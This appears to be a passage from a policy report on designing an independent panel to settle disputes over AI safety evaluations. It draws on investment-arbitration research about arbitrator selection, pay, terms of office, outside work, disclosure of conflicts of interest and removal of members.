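In *Social Capital in the Arbitration Market*, Puig mapped the network of arbitrators formed by all 1,463 appointments to ICSID tribunals between 1972 and 2014. He found a tightly connected core and "preferential attachment", meaning that people who already have many appointments are the most likely to get the next one. In the simplest version of this process, someone with ten past appointments is ten times as likely to be chosen as someone with one. Early appointments therefore matter a lot, and Puig thinks cautious lawyers strengthen the effect by choosing names they already know.

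*The Revolving Door in International Investment Arbitration*, a later study by Langford, Behn and Lie with more data, confirmed that a small group of arbitrators held a large share of appointments, but it ranked the group's members differently. The study covered 1,039 cases, including many outside ICSID. The 25 busiest arbitrators, some of whom also worked as counsel, were 4 per cent of the 629 people who had sat, but they held 991 of the 2,676 appointments, or 37 per cent. Brigitte Stern had the most, with 88, of which states had made 82. Investors had made 50 of Charles Brower's 52 appointments.

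Langford and colleagues then gave more weight to chairing a tribunal than to sitting as a party's appointee. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who had chaired 38 of her 56 cases, moved ahead of Stern to first place. The researchers set the weights by judgement, so the ranking is a better guide to who holds senior positions than to who changes other people's minds.

The core group of arbitrators was not diverse. According to Peinhardt and Miller, Puig found that 93 per cent of arbitrators were men and that two women, Stern and Kaufmann-Kohler, held three-quarters of the appointments that went to women. Only four of Langford and colleagues' 25 arbitrators came from outside the West, and all four lived or practised in the United States or Western Europe. *Does an Arbitrator’s Background Influence the Outcome of an Investor-State Arbitration?* (2018) cites an earlier count by Susan Franck in which most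 chairs came from high-income countries and none came from low-income ones.

It is harder to establish whether similar backgrounds lead to similar rulings. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, in *Who guards the guardians?*, quotes the legal scholar Stephan Schill as writing that arbitrators "share basic norms and outlooks". Rogers (2014), in *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators*, reports that defenders of the system think the complaint about a closed club is exaggerated. Donaubauer and colleagues describe two studies with different results. Franck's study of about 50 cases found no significant link between the wealth of the chair's country and the outcome. A much larger study by Behn and colleagues found that investors won more often when the chair came from a richer country. The larger sample deserves more weight, although neither study can show which rulings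 were wrong.

An AI panel would start with an even smaller pool. Drawing members by lot prevents preferential attachment, because past appointments do not change anyone's odds, but it cannot add people to the roster. The council that keeps the roster should therefore recruit from outside AI, for example among people who test medical devices, design examinations or investigate industrial accidents. It should also widen the group eligible to chair, because if only four people qualify, each will lead about a quarter of all cases.

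### Lawyers, specialists and assessors

Lawyers are good at interpreting a disputed threshold, running a fair hearing and writing reasons that will survive an appeal, but they can struggle with a disputed measurement. The three arbitrators who upheld Claudia Pechstein's doping ban in 2009 were lawyers, and they had to choose between the two sides' blood specialists.

AI evaluation specialists know how elicitation changes a score, while domain experts know the harm itself. In the worked case, an evaluation specialist could tell whether the developer's test drew out the model's full ability, but a professional penetration tester could better judge whether the evaluator's hints gave the model something a real attacker would lack.

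Suppose specialists are right 85 per cent of the time on technical questions and 60 per cent on questions of wording, and that lawyers are the reverse. If everyone votes independently, the majority is right this often:

| Panel | Technical question | Question of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Two lawyers, one specialist | 77% | 88% |
| One lawyer, two specialists | 88% | 77% |
| Two lawyers, three specialists | 91% | 85% |
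| One lawyer, four specialists | 95% | 77% |

One technical seat on the panel is too few. If a specialist sits with two lawyers, they can outvote her, and the panel's technical rulings are then worse than hers would be alone (77 per cent correct against 85 per cent, using invented figures for illustration). If the lawyers defer to her instead, she decides every technical question and nobody on the panel can check her work.

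Several courts give technical members a full vote. When Germany's Federal Patent Court decides whether a patent is invalid, three technically trained judges usually sit with two lawyers. The European Patent Office's technical boards of appeal normally have two technical members and one lawyer. According to a post on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, one advantage of letting an institution appoint a whole arbitration tribunal is that it can seat engineers or accountants beside lawyers.

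The World Trade Organization (WTO) has also relied less on lawyers. Donaubauer and colleagues cite research by Joost Pauwelyn showing that most members of its dispute panels had worked in government, and that they were less likely than ICSID arbitrators to have law degrees or to be appointed repeatedly. Pauwelyn (2017) noted that support for the WTO's system remained high while investment arbitration was under attack. That support did not last, and the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it could no longer hear cases in December 2019.

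None of this measures whether technical members make rulings more accurate, and there seems to be no study that does. Courts tend to use technical members in technical cases, so a simple comparison with other cases would mislead. Later tests of the same model could provide better evidence of whether an AI panel's rulings were accurate.

Assessors, the main alternative to voting expert members, sit with the judges and advise them but do not vote. England's Admiralty Court has long used experienced mariners as assessors on seamanship in collision cases. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows both approaches. A court can choose two or more scientific experts to sit without a vote, while disputes over subjects such as fisheries can go to a special tribunal of voting experts.

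Assessors advise the panel but do not vote, which limits the influence of a biased one, and the panel can call on a different assessor for each problem. This suits narrow subjects that come up once, such as a particular type of industrial control software. But judges who cannot evaluate the advice may simply adopt it, in which case the assessor decides the point without signing the ruling. The parties may also never learn what the assessor told the judges. In a 2004 collision case, the English Court of Appeal held that the parties should have a chance to comment on such advice before the judge relies on it. A panel for AI disputes should go further and put the advice in writing for the parties to comment on. It should do the same with any facts that voting specialists bring from their own work, since the parties cannot correct a mistake they don't know about.

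### A panel for the worked case

The worked case is mostly a technical dispute about elicitation, with one question of wording about what the threshold covers. An administrator could draw five voting members by lot from these groups:

- **Chair:** a former judge or experienced arbitrator who has never worked for a developer or an evaluator.
- **Two AI evaluation specialists:** one who used to work for a developer and one who used to work for an evaluator.
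- **A measurement specialist:** a statistician or test designer from outside the AI industry.
- **A cybersecurity expert:** someone who tests real networks by attacking them with the owners' permission, and who has no ties to either side.

If the two evaluation specialists are loyal to their old employers, their votes will usually cancel out. The chair, the measurement specialist and the cybersecurity expert would then decide the case, and under the assumptions above they would be right on about 88 per cent of technical questions. If the evaluation specialists are neutral, the figure is 95 per cent. They hold only two of the five votes, so they cannot decide a case by themselves because of a belief common among people who test AI models.

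The panel is weaker on wording, at about 77 per cent, so the chair should circulate a written analysis of the threshold before anyone votes on it. The technical members should need a good reason to depart from that analysis. A court can also correct a mistake about wording much more easily than a mistake about elicitation. If the panel needs a new test, separate experts should run it so that no member judges their own work.

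Other disputes need a different mix. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was first about what OpenAI's framework meant, so a panel for that case should have had a second lawyer in place of the measurement specialist. For a finding about biological weapons, a virologist would replace the cybersecurity expert. The administrator should choose the mix based on the written claim and the reply, before drawing any names, so that neither side can argue for a particular kind of expert after seeing who else is on the panel.

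## Pay, terms of office and outside work

The five members drawn for the worked case may have no stake in it, but most of them will want work afterwards. Dunoff and Giorgetti (2019), in *Lack of Independence and Impartiality of Arbitrators*, describe impartial adjudicators as people whose rulings depend only on the law, free of financial, political, ideological or personal influence. The hope of future work is a financial influence, even if neither party appoints the panel. A member who wants another case has a reason to please whoever hands out cases, whether that is a party, an appointing authority or the council that keeps the roster. A member who plans to leave may want to please a future employer.

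### Why an honest member might rule wrongly

Klement and Neeman's model in *Does Information About Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* shows when the need to look neutral will lead an honest arbitrator to rule wrongly. In the model, partisan arbitrators always vote for the side they favour, while honest ones prefer to rule correctly but also want to be hired again. The parties can only suspect which kind an arbitrator is, perhaps from where the arbitrator used to work. No arbitrator hears more than two cases.

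An honest panel member who once worked for a developer can have a reason to rule against it even when it is right, because ruling for it makes her look partisan. For example, suppose evaluators think there is a 50 per cent chance that she is a partisan, and that partisans always rule for the developer while honest members do so half the time. A ruling against the developer would clear her, but a ruling for it would raise the suspicion to about 67 per cent, because partisans would make two-thirds of such rulings.

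Whether she does so depends on her fee. Count the satisfaction of one correct ruling as 1 and the fee for one case as *b*. A wrong ruling costs her 1 now. A second case would be worth 1 + *b*, since she would earn the fee and, with no third case to hope for, would rule correctly. If the wrong ruling raises her chance of getting the second case by Δ, she comes out ahead when

Δ × (1 + *b*) > 1

If the fee matters as much to an adjudicator as ruling correctly (*b* = 1), she gains from a wrong ruling only if it raises her chance of reappointment by more than 50 percentage points. If the fee matters nine times as much, the threshold falls to 10 points. In this model, a higher fee therefore tempts more adjudicators to rule wrongly, although good pay is often supposed to keep judges honest.

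Klement and Neeman compare three ways of choosing an arbitrator:

| Method | Does an honest newcomer rule correctly? | Who gets the case |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | Always | Anyone on the roster, including partisans |
| Each side strikes one of three names, without seeing past rulings | Always | The middle candidate of the three |
| Each side strikes one of three names after seeing past rulings | Not if the fee is high and she is under strong suspicion | Often someone whose past rulings have cleared her |

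When some arbitrators favour one side and some the other, letting the parties strike names without seeing past rulings leads to more accurate decisions than a random draw, because it removes the most suspect candidates. Showing the parties past rulings improves accuracy further if fees are low. If fees are high enough, every honest newcomer under suspicion rules against the side she is thought to favour, and is right only half the time. Klement and Neeman show that publishing records can then make rulings less accurate overall.

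A panel for AI disputes should publish its rulings, so it could not hide its members' records. This is a reason to draw members by lot. Rulings then have no effect on who gets the next case (Δ is zero), so the prospect of another fee, however large, gives members no reason to favor either side.

A random draw is also safer than letting each side strike a candidate if the roster leans one way. Suppose three candidates have a 10, 80 and 90 per cent chance of favouring developers. The developer strikes the first and the evaluator strikes the third, which leaves the candidate with an 80 per cent chance. A random draw among the three would lower the average chance to 60 per cent.

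The problem arises because the parties can see how an arbitrator ruled but not whether the ruling was right. Klement and Neeman note that information about accuracy would only help but hardly ever exists. When later tests of a model show whether a ruling was right, the administrator should publish the results next to each member's votes, so that a member who correctly ruled against developers three times does not look partisan.

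### Evidence on competition for appointments

In American disputes between investors and their brokers, arbitrators' competition for appointments helps the brokers, who are better informed. *Private Selection and Arbitration Neutrality* (Klement and Neeman, 2010) summarises a study by Choi, Fisch and Pritchard, who found that letting the parties control selection gave arbitrators more reason to favour brokers. Investors could screen out arbitrators with visible conflicts of interest, but were worse at detecting a general sympathy for the industry. Egan and colleagues estimate that the average consumer's award would rise by about $24,000 if arbitrators no longer competed to seem friendly to the industry.

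Competition has a different effect when the two sides are equally well informed. Ashenfelter and Bloom found no consistent bias among arbitrators in such disputes, and suggested that arbitrators avoid extreme rulings and try to predict what other arbitrators would decide. This behaviour protects the parties from favouritism but would be a bad habit on a technical panel, where a member who spots a shared mistake should say so.

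There is weaker evidence that investment arbitrators overcorrect, as Klement and Neeman's model predicts. Peinhardt and Miller report that Rao (2021) found that ICSID arbitrators tended to vote against their prior reputations. For example, an arbitrator known for siding with investors would become more likely to side with a state, perhaps to look neutral. Peinhardt and Miller also find that dissents help arbitrators win later appointments from the parties.

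But a similar pattern can arise by chance. If an arbitrator votes twice for each side in four cases, and her first vote is for the investor, two of her remaining three votes must be for the state. She will seem to be correcting her reputation even if the order was random. A fair test therefore has to shuffle the order of each arbitrator's votes and check whether the real swings are larger than the shuffled ones. In ICSID cases registered before 2016, they were not. Overcorrection is still a plausible danger, but we shouldn't assume it is common.

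### Arbitrators who also work as counsel

Many investment arbitrators also act as counsel or expert witnesses in other cases, a practice lawyers call "double hatting". An arbitrator who reads a treaty clause broadly in one case could cite that ruling for a client who needs the same reading in another. She may also favour a law firm that could hire her as an expert. Langford, Behn and Lie found that in about 47 per cent of the cases they studied, at least one arbitrator was working as counsel in another case at the same time. This figure measures how often the opportunity arose, not whether it changed any rulings.

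The usual defence of letting adjudicators keep their legal practice is that newcomers cannot live on their first one or two appointments. If they had to give up practice, only people who were already rich, retired or established as arbitrators could afford to sit. This is a reasonable objection to a total ban if members are paid by the case, but a much weaker one if they receive a salary.

UNCITRAL's code of conduct for arbitrators, adopted in 2023, limits outside work but does not ban it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a sitting arbitrator may not act as counsel or expert witness in another case that concerns the same government measure, the same or related parties, or the same provisions of the same treaty. The first two restrictions continue for three years after the case ends, and the third for one year. An arbitrator can still work as counsel in unrelated investment cases. The code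 applies only where a treaty or the parties adopt it. CETA, the agreement between the EU and Canada, is stricter because it bars members of its planned tribunal from acting as counsel, or as a party's expert or witness, in any investment dispute.

A salaried post does not by itself prevent outside work. Giemza found in *Moonlighting Revisited* that judges of the International Court of Justice, who draw United Nations salaries, had sat in more than 10 per cent of known investment arbitrations and almost a third of ICSID annulment proceedings. They often presided or sat as the state's appointee. States elect the court's judges and had appointed some of them as arbitrators, so those judges may have had two reasons to stay on good terms with governments. In 2018 the court decided that its serving members should no longer take such cases.

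In AI disputes, the rule on outside work should cover members' interests in the disputed question as well as their ties to the parties. For example, a panel member might rule that a fair cyber test allows ten attempts per task while she is advising an evaluator whose own tests allow ten. The ruling would make her client's work more credible even if the client had nothing to do with the case. Members should therefore do no paid work for any developer or evaluator while on the roster. They can still teach and do research that neither group funds.

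### The Gujarat audit experiment

The best evidence on changing who pays comes from pollution audits in India. In Gujarat, industrial plants with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the regulator. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke auditors' licences for filing false reports. But plants still chose and paid their own auditors. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, often less than honest measurements would have cost.

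Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around two large cities and randomly put about half of them under new rules, which had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- **Payment:** a central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
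- **Rechecking:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of these false readings fell just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. Auditors working under the new rules were 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent, less likely to report false compliance. Some firms worked under both sets of rules in the same season, and the improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's audits under the two sets. So the new rules changed how auditors behaved and did not just attract honest ones.

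Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. The dirtiest plants cut the most. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for readings far above the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the new rules produced the results, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. A plant could undo the effect of higher pay with a bribe if nobody rechecked the readings. Rechecking would do less if plants still chose their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. And a randomly assigned auditor on too low a fee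 could not afford to take the readings. A designer who copies only the central fund therefore has no evidence that it will work.

The results apply more directly to AI evaluators than to panel members, because an evaluator, like a pollution auditor, takes a measurement that someone else can repeat. Regulators could also look for the same warning sign. If developers with a threshold of 50 tasks kept reporting scores of 47, 48 and 49, somebody should rerun their tests. But pollution auditors used a standard procedure, while two honest evaluators can get different scores by making different choices about elicitation, so rechecking is a fair test of honesty only if the rules fix those choices in advance.

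Accuracy bonuses suit panel members less well. Many of their rulings would be about what a threshold means, which no test can check, and most members would hear too few technical cases for anyone to tell skill from luck. The panel can still copy random assignment and central payment, and rely on published retests to expose poor judgement.

### Salaries, fees and terms

Panel members have a financial interest in more cases if they are paid by the case, and in longer cases if they are paid by the hour. *Arbitrators as Advisors*, a study of 479 practitioners registered with ICSID between 1974 and 2023, found that states with more arbitration practitioners were more likely to amend their treaties in ways that made it easier for investors to bring claims. Practitioners may have advised governments to make these changes because they would bring lawyers more work. But states that expect many claims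 may also train more arbitrators, so the correlation is only suggestive. An AI panel could influence its own workload more directly, because each vague ruling on what a threshold means would make another dispute more likely.

Salaries remove that interest but cost money even when nobody files a case. They make the most sense for the AI evaluation specialists, who would otherwise have to earn their living from the developers and evaluators they judge. A retired judge, a university statistician or a virologist usually has another income, so a fixed daily rate for a capped number of days would be enough.

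Renewable terms recreate the problem that salaries are meant to solve, because members must please whoever decides on renewal. Judges of the International Court of Justice serve nine-year terms and can stand again. Peinhardt and Miller cite research suggesting that this makes them more answerable to their home states. They also cite Hall's study of elected American state judges, who tended to suppress their dissents in death penalty cases to avoid a backlash from voters. The European Court of Human Rights switched in 2010 from renewable six-year terms to single nine-year terms. CETA's members would serve five years, renewable once, so during their first term they would depend for reappointment on the governments that appear before them.

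Adjudicators limited to a single term cannot seek renewal, but they may still rule with their next job in mind. American federal appeals judges have life tenure, yet some adjust their rulings when they have a chance of promotion to the Supreme Court, according to another study that Peinhardt and Miller cite. An AI panel member's next job might well be at a developer, and a short term brings that job closer. However, a specialist who spends nine years away from testing models would know little about current ones. Single terms of about three years for evaluation specialists and six for chairs, whose skills go out of date more slowly, seem a sensible compromise.

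### Levies and filing fees

The panel could be funded by filing fees or by a levy on developers. Suppose it employs six evaluation specialists at $300,000 each, spends $700,000 on daily fees for other members and $500,000 on staff, and sets aside $600,000 for members who have just left (explained below). That comes to $3.6 million a year. If filing fees had to cover it all, each fee would be $360,000 with ten cases a year and $1.8 million with two. A university group could not pay either amount. A panel funded by fees would also need a steady supply of disputes to stay open.

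If the six companies that signed the White House accord split the same budget equally, each would pay $600,000 a year, the top of the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for one limited audit. Each company would owe this amount whether it won or lost, and even in years when it had no case. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is already funded in a similar way, mainly through a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers. These are the auditors' clients, and they cannot withhold the fee when they dislike the board's decisions.

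Brundage and colleagues list other ways to fund outside assessors, including payments from insurers, regulator-run pools and large business users of AI. They see particular merit in insurers and regulators as payers, but recommend no model because evidence is so limited. An insurer is a good client for an auditor because it wants to know the true risk, but a worse sponsor for a panel because a ruling that a model is dangerous could cost the insurer money.

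A voluntary levy leaves the panel dependent on the companies it judges, because one that loses a case can stop paying. Until a law makes the levy compulsory, the contracts that set up the panel should require each developer to deposit three years of contributions in advance. A small filing fee, returned if the panel accepts the case, could discourage frivolous claims without keeping out poorer evaluators.

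### A small pool of experts

Strict rules on past and future employment are hard to adopt because there are few experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that dedicated organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff, Apollo Research had 15 to 20, and UK AISI had more than 100 technical staff. People also move between these organisations and the developers, which is why Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods.

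A long ban on recent developer staff would shrink the pool of adjudicators substantially. Suppose 300 people are qualified to sit, and 30 of them left a developer in each of the past five years. A one-year ban would exclude 30 people, a three-year ban 90 and a five-year ban 150. Those excluded would include the people who know most about how developers currently test their models.

A narrower rule would protect the parties with fewer drawbacks. Former staff could join the roster a year after leaving a developer or evaluator, but could not hear cases involving that employer for five years. Someone who left OpenAI two years ago could rule on a Google model but not on one of OpenAI's. A former employee may still share the industry's outlook, but the panel's mix of backgrounds already provides some protection against that.

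Bans on later jobs are harder to get right. If a member can join a developer the day after ruling in its favour, outsiders will suspect a deal even where there was none. But a long unpaid ban would put off anyone who needs a salary, leaving the seats to academics with secure posts and people who are already wealthy. A paid ban gets expensive. With six specialists serving three-year terms, two leave each year, and paying each a year's salary to stay away from developers and evaluators costs the $600,000 in the budget above. A three-year ban would cost $1.8 million a year, because the panel would be paying six former specialists at any time, as many as it has serving.

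A paid one-year ban is probably enough, with a longer ban only for companies whose cases the member decided. Even that may need legislation, because California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop people from taking their next job. A former member who signed one might be free to break it.

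## Disclosing conflicts of interest and removing a member

Rules on pay and outside work cover the ties that a designer can foresee. The panel also has to find out about other ties, such as a member's marriage to someone who works for the developer, and remove anyone whose ties are too close. In arbitration, arbitrators disclose their connections to the case, and a party that objects to one of them can bring a challenge, a formal request to remove that person.

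### What arbitrators must disclose

UNCITRAL's *Code of Conduct for Arbitrators in International Investment Dispute Resolution* (2024), which limits double roles, also contains a detailed duty to disclose. Arbitrators must report certain ties whether or not they think them important. Arbitrators and courts also often consult the International Bar Association's guidelines (IBA, 2024), though these do not override the law or the rules of a case. ICSID's rules (2022) give a new arbitrator 20 days to accept the appointment and sign a declaration. ICSID's form for arbitrators requires much the same information as its *Conciliator Declaration*.

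| | UNCITRAL code | IBA guidelines | ICSID rules and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Anything likely to raise justifiable doubts about independence or impartiality | Anything that may raise doubts "in the eyes of the parties" | Anything that might reasonably make someone question the arbitrator's independence |
| Specific items | Financial, business, professional and close personal ties to parties, lawyers, other arbitrators, experts and funders; recent investment cases | A list of examples, such as repeat appointments by one party or a close friendship with its lawyer | Significant ties to parties, lawyers, other arbitrators and funders; other investment cases |
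| How far back | Five years for most listed items; no limit for anything that raises justifiable doubts | Three years for most past ties | Five years for relationships |
| If the arbitrator omits something | Does not by itself prove bias | Does not by itself prove bias | The rules set no automatic penalty |

The IBA guidelines set a lower bar for disclosing a conflict than for removing an arbitrator. Arbitrators must disclose anything that might make the parties doubt their impartiality, but a challenge should succeed only if a reasonable outsider would share that doubt.

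The guidelines also sort common situations into coloured lists. An arbitrator with a significant financial interest in a party cannot sit, even if both sides agree (the non-waivable Red List). One who holds shares in a party that is a private company can sit only if everyone expressly agrees (the waivable Red List). A material holding in a publicly traded company is on the Orange List, so the arbitrator must disclose it but can sit unless a party objects within 30 days. A trivial holding in a publicly traded company is on the Green List and needs no disclosure.

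Arbitrators who omit something from their disclosures often keep their seats. In *Tidewater v. Venezuela* (2010), the investors challenged Brigitte Stern, who had not mentioned in her declaration that Venezuela had appointed her in three other cases. The other two arbitrators rejected the challenge, partly because the appointments were already public. But in 2020 an ICSID committee annulled a €128 million award against Spain in the Eiser case because one arbitrator had not disclosed that he had worked with the investors' damages expert while acting as a lawyer in other cases.

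Members should not be removed automatically for every omission, because a losing party could then search a member's past for a forgotten conference trip. But if omissions carried no penalty, members would have little reason to search their own records. An AI panel could remove a member who knowingly conceals a tie, or who omits one that would have kept them off the case, and let members correct other omissions. It should also adopt the rule in UNCITRAL's code that a candidate must turn down the appointment if a confidentiality agreement prevents them from disclosing a tie that raises justifiable doubts.

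### When disclosure backfires

Disclosure is only useful if people can do something about the conflict once they know of it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this with jars of coins. Estimators saw a jar briefly from a distance and guessed how much money it held. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them a suggested value. The researchers paid estimators for accurate guesses. They paid some advisers when the estimator guessed accurately and others when the estimator guessed high.

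Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $20 when it was undisclosed and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but by less than the advisers had inflated it, so disclosure left them with worse guesses and less money. In a 2011 paper, the same researchers found evidence that advisers exaggerate both to make up for the discount they expect and because they feel freer to mislead someone they have warned. People discounted biased advice more successfully when they could compare it with unbiased advice.

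Later experiments produced less alarming results. Ismayilov and Potters (2013) reported that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Church and Kuang (2009) found that disclosure worked better when the person receiving the advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who had to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid one, and their advice improved.

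These were mostly short laboratory tasks, and a panel member has professional duties that a student guessing about coins doesn't have. A panel also differs because nobody can discount a vote. If a member discloses that she owns shares in the developer and then votes for it, her vote still counts as one of five. Disclosure should therefore come early enough for candidates to give up the conflicting interest or turn down the case, and someone must have the power to remove those who do neither.

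### Who can remove an arbitrator, and how often it happens

The test for removing an arbitrator depends on which rules govern the case. Under the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, "justifiable doubts" about impartiality or independence are enough. The IBA considers doubts justifiable if a reasonable, informed outsider would think the arbitrator was likely to be influenced by something other than the merits. The ICSID Convention makes removal harder by requiring a "manifest" lack of the qualities an arbitrator needs, which include being someone who can be relied on to exercise independent judgement.

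The gap between the two tests has narrowed since 2013, when the president of the World Bank removed an arbitrator in the Blue Bank case. The president accepted that an appearance of bias is enough for removal at ICSID, but the problem must still be evident. A tie that needs a long explanation might raise justifiable doubts without being manifest.

ICSID also leaves the decision to the arbitrator's colleagues on the tribunal. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Some Highlights of the Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules* (2022) calls this a "much-criticized feature" of the system. The colleagues may have to work with the person for years if they reject the challenge, and they might face similar challenges themselves. The president of the World Bank decides instead if the colleagues are evenly divided, or if the challenge is to a sole arbitrator or a majority of the tribunal. Since 2022 the colleagues have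 also been able to pass the decision to the president for any reason. Under the UNCITRAL Rules, an appointing authority from outside the tribunal decides.

Challenges at ICSID rarely succeed. ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* lists 128 rulings between 1982 and February 2026, of which eight (about 6 per cent) upheld the challenge, 119 rejected it and one has no recorded outcome. The rulings come from 100 cases, about one in eleven of the 1,085 that ICSID had registered by the end of 2025, according to ICSID's *2026 Special Issue on Contract Cases* (2026).

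But a challenge can remove an arbitrator without a ruling. The arbitrator resigns in about a quarter of challenges, sometimes just to spare the parties a delay. If 6 per cent of the remaining challenges succeed, the arbitrator leaves in about 30 per cent of all challenges (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.06). A party may therefore find even a weak objection worth making.

Challenges seem to have succeeded more often recently. Four of the 24 rulings since July 2022 upheld the challenge, compared with four of the 103 earlier rulings with a recorded outcome. These numbers are small, and the list does not show whether the standard has loosened or parties have brought better challenges. Many of the earlier challenges may have been weak. In *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela* alone, ICSID lists eight rulings between 2012 and 2022, all rejecting the challenge.

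A panel for AI disputes should use the "justifiable doubts" test for removing a member and let someone outside the panel apply it. A high bar for removal makes some sense in investment arbitration, where removing an arbitrator may deprive a party of the person it chose. If an administrator draws members by lot, neither side loses a member it chose, and the administrator can draw a replacement.

### When earlier opinions disqualify

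Some challenges concern an arbitrator's views rather than relationships. Lawyers call this an "issue conflict". The American Society of International Law and the International Council for Commercial Arbitration set up a joint task force to study the problem. *Issue Conflicts in Investor-State Arbitration* (2016), the task force's report, says that some members thought issue conflicts were perhaps the biggest threat to the credibility of investment arbitration, while others were unconvinced.

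The most useful ruling came in a case between India and the investors in Devas, a telecoms company. India challenged two arbitrators who had already ruled, in cases against Argentina, on when a state can invoke its "essential security interests". Peter Tomka, then president of the International Court of Justice, removed only the one who had also defended his view in an academic article after other panels had criticised it. Tomka reasoned that having expressed a view is not enough for removal. The arbitrator must appear to have prejudged an issue on which the parties can reasonably expect "an open mind".

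An arbitrator's prior knowledge of the facts can be a bigger problem than an opinion about the law. In the Caratube case, two arbitrators removed their colleague because he had sat in an earlier case that was also against Kazakhstan and involved similar facts and one of the same witnesses. In *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2010), two arbitrators rejected a challenge to their colleague, a scholar who had written about legal questions likely to arise in the case.

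The IBA makes a similar distinction. A general legal opinion in an article or lecture is on its Green List, but public advocacy of a position on the case itself, including on social media, is on the Orange List. CETA requires candidates to disclose more, including public advocacy on any issue in dispute.

In AI disputes, this question will often arise for people who have published forecasts of catastrophe or dismissed them. Somebody who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 per cent, or who calls such forecasts science fiction, has not prejudged whether the developer's test in the worked case was adequate. A developer would also struggle to argue that concern about extinction is disqualifying, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

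Such beliefs can still affect a ruling, because they change how a member weighs the two possible mistakes. Suppose a member thinks that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is *k* times as bad as wrongly restricting a safe one, and that the model is above the threshold with probability *p*. Clearing it has an expected cost of *p* × *k*, and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. She will prefer to restrict it when

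*p* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

Members who agree completely about the evidence could still vote differently, because they may disagree about which mistake is worse. A member who considers the two mistakes equally bad (*k* = 1) needs to be more than 50 per cent sure that the model is above the threshold. One who fears catastrophe and sets *k* at 9 needs to be only 10 per cent sure. A sceptic who worries more about needless delay and sets *k* at 0.25 needs to be 80 per cent sure.

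The panel can reduce this problem by specifying how sure members must be, for instance by requiring that a crossing be more likely than not. A forecast then matters much less, and a challenge should succeed only if the member seems unwilling to apply the rule. Someone would be open to challenge if they had written that panels should always err on the side of caution, whatever their rules require, or that no safety rule should ever delay a release.

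Narrower statements deserve more attention than forecasts. A security researcher who has repeatedly written that language models cannot do real hacking, or a researcher who has argued that developers' own tests always understate ability, is closer to having prejudged the worked case than someone who expects AI to end civilisation. Both should disclose what they wrote. Whether they can sit should depend on how categorical it was and whether they have ever changed their minds when the evidence changed. Anyone who has publicly taken a side on whether the right score is 44 or 57 should not sit.

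### A disclosure schedule for AI disputes

AI research has few disclosure practices that a panel could build on. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier models from 0 to 2 for how fully they described various parts of the work. The reports came from developers and outside evaluators. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information about how the auditors were selected and paid. Only three reports contained any, and developers wrote all three. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so they don't show whether anyone had a conflict.

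In a recent proposal for outside testing, Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial relationships and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. AEF-1, a recent standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. An adjudication panel should have stricter rules than either, because its members judge other people's tests and nobody checks their decisions by repeating the vote.

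Equity is the clearest conflict of interest. Someone with $500,000 in an index fund that holds 6 per cent of its money in Google's parent company has $30,000 invested in that company. If a ruling moved the share price by 2 per cent, she would gain or lose $600. A former employee with $2 million of shares in a private developer would gain or lose $40,000 from the same percentage change. The panel can ignore broad funds, which most people with a pension own, but should exclude anyone with direct holdings or options in the developer in the dispute. It should also exclude anyone with such holdings in the developer's rivals, which may benefit if its release is late.

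Equity can also come with conditions. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents warned departing staff that they could lose vested equity if they did not sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the press reported it. A panel member under such a threat could hardly rule freely, so former staff who serve on a panel should disclose any agreement that limits what they can say about a developer.

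The panel needs a separate rule for employers' revenue, because a member's firm may work for a party even if the member does not. The IBA in principle treats arbitrators as sharing the identity of their firm or employer, but considers the circumstances of each case. For a panel hearing AI disputes, a simple cut-off would be quicker to apply. A member could not sit if a party had supplied more than, say, 2 per cent of the employer's revenue in the past year. At a large university, the test should apply to the member's department or laboratory, where dependence on one donor is more likely.

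| Interest | What to disclose | How far back | When to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares and options | Direct holdings in any AI developer, including those of a spouse or partner | Current, and any sold in the past year | Any current holding |
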